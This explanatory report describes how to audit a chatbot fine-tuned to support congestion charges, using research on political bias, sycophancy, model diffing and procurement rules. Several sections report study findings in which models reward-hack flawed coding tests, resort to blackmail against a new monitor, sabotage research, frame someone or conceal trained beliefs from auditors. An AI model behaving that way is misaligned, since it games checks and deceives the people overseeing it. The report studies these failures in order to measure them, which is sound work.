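The chatbot may also keep its stance in some tasks without the stance affecting what it learns next. Slocum and colleagues judged the depth of implanted facts partly by whether models used them in other tasks and defended them when challenged. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a later experiment that suggests such tests can miss this limitation.

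The experiment concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in a test without doing the task. Learning to do this can lead to wider misconduct, as training on insecure code can. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to say in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the wider misconduct mostly doesn't follow. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting a belief in the model beforehand would give the same protection.

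Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented exploiting flawed tests as compatible with good conduct, because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The training worked by the usual measures. The model expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, applied it to related tasks, and defended it in debates and under hostile prompts. It also judged its own cheating more favourably.

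Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and it learned to cheat almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. The four models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while five trained without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. Training with inoculation prompts and no documents produced scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

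The documents therefore didn't prevent the wider misconduct, and the models trained on them ended up misbehaving more. Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had raised misconduct in the blackmail test. But the models trained on documents still had higher misconduct scores when the researchers left that test out.

A second set of documents did shape later learning. About 19,000 texts described models that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. After Llama was trained on these texts, learning to cheat made it reason about consequences much more often, an effect that did not appear in the original Llama. Jose and Stastny think that pretraining had already linked cheating with general misconduct, and that their documents could create a new link but not undo an old one. They suspect that the 56,000 documents even strengthened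 the old link. They tested only one model on one set of coding tasks, so larger or more specific sets of documents might still succeed.

The company could run into a similar problem if it tried to keep its stance from spreading to other topics. Suppose it first trains the chatbot on documents that present congestion charges as neither left-wing nor right-wing, and the chatbot comes to agree and defends this view in debate. Training it on answers in favour of the charge might still move it left on prisons and guns, because the old association between the charge and left-wing politics remains. The company couldn't detect this by asking the chatbot about the association. It would have to run the later training on a copy of the chatbot and measure how far the stance spreads.

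### From advice to action

Training a model on what to say can change what it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it worked on its own with software tools and could reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after different kinds of training.

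| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, in a larger amount | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

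In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without any tools. Training on this data still improved the model's behavior in test scenarios where it had to act, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved test results but did not reduce misconduct on the audit. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the two approaches equally good.

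Training on advice reduced misconduct only slightly when the researchers skipped the final step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons, so the two sets of similar scenarios are a cleaner comparison. The model behaved well in both sets, but misconduct fell much more after training on the set in which it also explained its values.

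This suggests that the company could replace some of the 200 short endorsements with longer answers that help a council weigh the charge against other options and explain the choice. That might do more to get the charge into transport plans, though the experiment concerned serious misconduct, not a policy position.

Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap between knowing a character's views and adopting them. Models trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The company could check its chatbot for the same gap by asking for its view twice, once using the chatbot's name and once using "you".

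These results are compatible with Jose and Stastny's. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Jose and Stastny's training rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues state that they don't claim their methods would protect a model in tasks that reward cheating.

Seven months later, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some newer results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations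 and on larger models. But those problems already had public benchmarks, and the transport company has none for whether a model's support for a congestion charge affects the transport plans it writes.

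## How to audit a fine-tune that carries values

There is no ready-made benchmark, so the transport company has to design its own audit. It can check whether the chatbot now holds the stance the company chose, and whether training changed anything else. A campaign group that wants a chatbot to argue for congestion charges will care most about the stance, while a city that wants to use the same chatbot for housing advice will care most about the other changes.

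A questionnaire given before and after training can get both answers wrong, in either direction. The table gives one example of each error.

| | Finds a change that isn't there | Misses a real change |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen stance | The chatbot learned to pick option A, which always meant "support" | The chatbot puts the charge in its transport plans but stays neutral when asked |
| Everything else | The chatbot's answers became noisier, which moved its averages toward the middle | The questionnaire has no question on the subject that changed |

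The last error is the hardest to avoid. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 50 examples of marketing copy for food supplements, with research behind every claim. A judge model scored how firmly GPT-4.1 pushed back when users described dangerous delusions, and the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59 after the training. A seller who checked the copy for accuracy and tone would have found nothing wrong. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests have the same weakness, because the tests can only detect shifts in the categories the team thought to include.

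### Who the model thinks is asking

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be giving the test. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used three sets of questions: the Political Compass Test, a 25-question political quiz from Pew, and 1,540 Pew survey questions with separate results for Democrats and Republicans.

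When the prompt said nothing about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three tests. The researchers then repeated the two shorter tests and the 500 most partisan survey questions, adding a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". The table shows how often the models' survey answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

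| Stated asker | Closer to Democrats, range over six models |
|---|---:|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

An asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI changed each model's figure by no more than five percentage points. On the Political Compass Test, the Republican asker moved five of the six models from left to right of centre. GPT-5, for example, went from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-4o, the sixth, moved from −1.12 to −0.50 but stayed left of centre.

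Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. That figure compares average distances between the models' answers and each party's. By share of questions, the models moved 28 to 62 points for the Republican and 10 to 17 for the Democrat, which is still lopsided but much less so. The models were already close to Democrats, so they had little room to move closer.

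The researchers' explanation is that models assume an unidentified asker wants a left-leaning answer. They had the models guess which answer the asker wanted on 30 of the questions. The models guessed the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time when the asker was unidentified, 87% when the asker was progressive and 19% when the asker was conservative. When asked who was probably behind the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, often because the questions were multiple choice. These guesses fit the explanation but don't prove that the same assumption produced the models' answers.

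Alternatively, the models may have taken "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift, but argue that it can't explain all of it, because models that started further left also moved further right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence, because a model playing a Republican would also have further to go if it started further left, and with only six models, a correlation of 0.80 just misses significance at the 5% level. Better evidence comes from a version in which the asker was a researcher at a conservative or liberal think tank. That wording gives the model no role to play, yet it produced the same lopsided pattern, though a weaker one.

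Comparing a model before and after training removes some of this problem. If both versions adjust their answers to the asker in the same way, the adjustment cancels out when you subtract one score from the other. But training may change how the model adjusts. The company's training data contains 200 questions from an unidentified user, all answered in favour of the charge. The chatbot may have learned to support the charge, or only to predict that users want to hear support. The table gives invented scores for both cases.

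| Asker | Starting model | Learned the stance | Learned to expect a supporter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unidentified | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Campaigner for the charge | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Driver who opposes the charge | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The shift is 1.0 in both cases with an unidentified asker, but with the driver it is 1.0 in one case and zero in the other. An audit should therefore include askers on both sides and report the results for each, as Törnberg and Schimmel recommend. Which ordinary asker the audit uses matters much less. Törnberg and Schimmel also tried a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American", and on the 30 most partisan questions these changed the average distance from Democrats' answers by less than 0.04, compared with 0.47 for the Republican.

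The Political Compass Test also has a flaw that affects comparisons over time. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, 36 of its 62 statements are right-wing and only 20 are left-wing, so a model that answered "agree" to every statement would score +0.26. If fine-tuning makes a model more agreeable, the test will record a move to the right.

### What the model will argue, discuss or refuse

Even a well-measured stance is only a single point and doesn't show what else a model will write. In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that people consider acceptable to voice. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) mapped such windows for 27 models. Each model wrote a short essay on every statement in the Political Compass Test, first with no assigned role and then as eight extreme characters, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with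 the statement. The eight characters' positions mark the edges of the model's window, and the window's size is the percentage of the political map inside those edges.

The windows covered between 0.3% of the map (Claude 2.1) and 67.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 were both very close to the centre by default, but GPT-4's window covered 45% of the map and DeepSeek-V2's less than 6%. The two models would have scored nearly the same on an ordinary questionnaire. Most models failed to reach authoritarian positions, or positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal, even when instructed to.

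A window may be small because the model refuses to argue for a position or because it is bad at playing a character, and Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's measure of area doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't show which statements made the window small. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi generated the essays at temperature zero (except for one model that didn't allow it), so the edges of each window are less certain than the percentages suggest.

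A useful audit compares the model's window before and after fine-tuning. The company can map the window on a single issue by asking the chatbot for its own view, the best case for the charge, the best case against it and a balanced briefing. Suppose two fine-tuned chatbots both support the charge. One still writes a good case against it on request, while the other refuses or changes the subject to clean air. The second has lost an ability that the starting model had, and a city council would probably object to that loss more than to the stance itself.

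### An audit in order

The company can preview the effects of a fine-tune before training anything. Graham and colleagues suggest putting five of the training examples in the starting model's prompt and running the planned tests on it. They also checked this method on other researchers' data. Fine-tuning a model to claim to be conscious led it to express various related preferences 31.5% of the time on average. With examples in the prompt, the rate was a similar 27.4%. Describing the persona in the prompt instead gave 82.3%, which would have been a misleading preview.

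The preview can also miss large effects, as it would have with the right-leaning economics answers. Examples of insecure code in a prompt didn't produce the broad misconduct that fine-tuning on such code causes. Graham and colleagues consider this result correct, because prompting can't override a model's safety training. But someone relying on the preview would have seen no sign of the problem. Although a shift in the preview is a good reason to expect one after training, seeing no shift does little to rule one out.

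The audit starts with keeping a working copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Saved answers aren't enough, because later steps involve arguing with that model and training it further. With LoRA, keeping the copy takes no extra work or storage. A company that rents a model depends on the provider to keep the same version available.

Next, the company trains a neutral control on the same number of examples and tokens, with the same settings. The control could learn balanced answers to the same 200 questions, or answers about something unrelated, such as lost property. Balanced answers isolate the effect of taking a side, but they may also shift the model's opinions. For example, balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. The unrelated control shows what any fine-tuning of this size would do. It is better to train both controls and to repeat each training run with different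 random seeds, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

The company should write down its test questions before it sees any results. The questions should cover the charge itself, related topics where a supporter of the charge would back some proposals and oppose others, distant topics such as prisons, and a few subjects, such as jigsaw puzzles, on which the model's answers shouldn't change at all. Each topic needs several paraphrases, both orders of any answer options, more than one asker and some open questions. The tests should also include ordinary tasks, such as drafting a transport plan. The person or judge model scoring the answers shouldn't be told which model wrote them.

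The next step is to argue with every version of the model from both sides. One simulated user opposes the charge and another supports it, with equally good arguments and the same number of turns. This shows whether the model defers to everyone or contradicts everyone.

Finally, the company trains all the versions on the same unrelated data and repeats the tests, so it can subtract any drift this training causes in the starting model. It then reports each property on its own line. Here is an invented report for the chatbot, with stances scored from −1 (oppose) to +1 (support).

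| Measure | Starting model | Balanced control | Trained chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stance on the charge | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Certainty | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Average shift on related topics | | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Stance after a user argues against the charge | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Stance after a user argues for the charge | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Stance after training on timetables | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
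| Transport plans that include a charge | 10% | 11% | 14% |

The chatbot's stance rose by 1.0, but the balanced control's rose by 0.3, so only 0.7 of the shift came from taking a side. Most of that difference remained after both the arguments and the timetables. But the chatbot included the charge in its plans only slightly more often than the control did. Averaging all these rows would suggest a moderately strong stance and hide how little it affects the chatbot's work. The campaign group might be satisfied with this chatbot, but a company that wanted more plans to include the charge would have to train it differently.

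### How many prompts are enough

An audit with too few prompts will miss small shifts. Suppose the company wants to detect a shift of 0.1, and scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.6. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a shift when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the two models answer separate sets of prompts, the standard formula for the number each model needs is:

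n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / 0.1² ≈ 565

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level (two-sided) and 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, detecting a shift of 0.05 instead of 0.10 would take four times as many prompts, about 2,260 per model.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number. Some questions draw more support than others from any model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that variation. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, the number of shared prompts is:

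n(paired) = n × (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the company needs about 283 prompts, and with 0.8 it needs 113. The same questions will often draw more support from both a fine-tuned model and its starting model, so pairing should usually help. The company can estimate the correlation from a small pilot. If training has scrambled the pattern of support across questions, the correlation will be close to zero and pairing will barely reduce the number of prompts needed.

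The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but ten paraphrases of one question are not independent. Suppose the company writes 57 questions with ten paraphrases each, and the scores for paraphrases of the same question are correlated at 0.5. The standard correction divides the 570 answers by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 104 independent prompts. Without pairing, the smallest shift the company could reliably detect would be about 0.23. Adding questions would help much more than adding paraphrases.

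Testing many topics further increases the number of prompts needed. With ten topics and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the tests are independent. Lowering the risk to 0.5% per topic keeps the total below 5%, but each topic then needs nearly 960 prompts instead of 565. Yes-or-no outcomes in long tasks require even larger samples. To detect the difference between 11% and 14% of transport plans, the company would need about 1,900 plans from each model.

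A result of "no significant change" should come with its margin of error. With 565 separate prompts per model and a measured shift of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to +0.07, so the company could rule out larger shifts. With 20 prompts per model, the interval would be about five times as wide, and the same result would mean very little. These intervals don't account for differences between training runs, so they apply only to the model the company tested, not to the next one it trains on the same data.

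### Looking for traces without knowing the topic

All of these tests depend on choosing the right questions. Model diffing instead compares the internals or raw outputs of two models to find what training changed. It could help an auditor who doesn't know what a fine-tune was for.

Activation Difference Lens, the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, runs the starting model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences over all the texts. The auditor can look up the words that an average difference most resembles, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model writes. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking writes recipes even when the prompt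 asks for a joke about a physicist.

The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, trained on false facts, harmful advice, a guessing game or a hidden love of cats. They gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activations. The first agent gave a detailed and largely correct description for only 30% of the models. The method worked about as well on ten of the models when the researchers compared them with the original pretrained model, so it may help an auditor who can't get the exact starting model.

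These traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always leaning toward baking. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made the agents fail in every setting the researchers tried. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. A developer who wanted to hide a stance could therefore do it fairly easily, and one who mixed in general data for good reasons might hide it by accident.

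Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a method that copes better with mixed data. It compares logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

Δ(v) = logit of token v in the fine-tuned model − logit of token v in the starting model

The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then reports the tokens that appear on the most lists. A token can rank highly even if neither model is likely to write it there, so the method detects changes too small to appear in the models' answers. It found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture the researchers tested, including one with twice as much web text as training text. That comparison used one small model trained on false facts about baking.

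Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a model from an auditing game. Other researchers had given the model 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal them. Some human teams had failed to uncover its secret after tens of hours. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favour chocolate in recipes. Different reference texts brought out different beliefs. For example, Spanish text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

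However, the researchers already had a list of beliefs to match these words against. An auditor who saw only "aluminum", "iron" and "copper" would suspect something about metals, but probably wouldn't guess that the trained belief was in quoting atomic numbers in brackets. Similarly, words such as "toll" and "congestion" would reveal the subject of the transport company's chatbot's training but not which side it takes, and a slight shift in its views on prisons might leave no trace. Neither paper's main tests involved a trained political stance. The methods are best used to suggest further questions for the model, and the auditor then has to measure its answers. Many customers also lack the access these methods require. Diff Mining needs the full logits from both models, and the activation method needs their internal states.

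### What developers and governments check

Developers' tests of political bias are usually narrower. Anthropic's benchmark, which Phan and colleagues also used, measures whether a model helps opposing sides equally. The company should use it in the task stage of its audit because it is good at detecting covert bias. But a chatbot could write equally good essays for and against the congestion charge and still recommend the charge whenever someone asked its view. Testing only the finished model also can't show how much of its slant came from a particular fine-tune, or whether the slant would remain after the next one.

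In December 2025, the director of the White House budget office instructed US federal agencies to write two principles into new contracts for language models (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The principles require models to be truthful and neutral, and the neutrality principle forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

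The memo mostly requires paperwork. Agencies must request a vendor's usage policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts, and for details of any fine-tuning by a vendor that didn't develop the model. The memo doesn't set a minimum number of prompts, require a comparison with the starting model or limit how large a shift can be. Its ban covers only intentional slant, not accidental shifts like the one that workplace advice caused in GPT-4.1.

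The rules changed again on October 19, 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, put its own contract clause into effect. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped a draft ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's usual regulations, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

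The Pentagon has kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave its buyers template documents for both White House principles in an October 20 memo and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

One part of the GSA clause comes close to requiring a before-and-after audit. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's output. If the transport company sold its chatbot to a federal agency and later retrained it on timetables, it would need to know whether the chatbot's slant had grown. It could find out by asking the old and new versions the same questions, provided it had kept the old version and asked enough questions. But the clause applies to changes under the contract, so a slant already in the chatbot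 when the agency bought it would not have to be reported.
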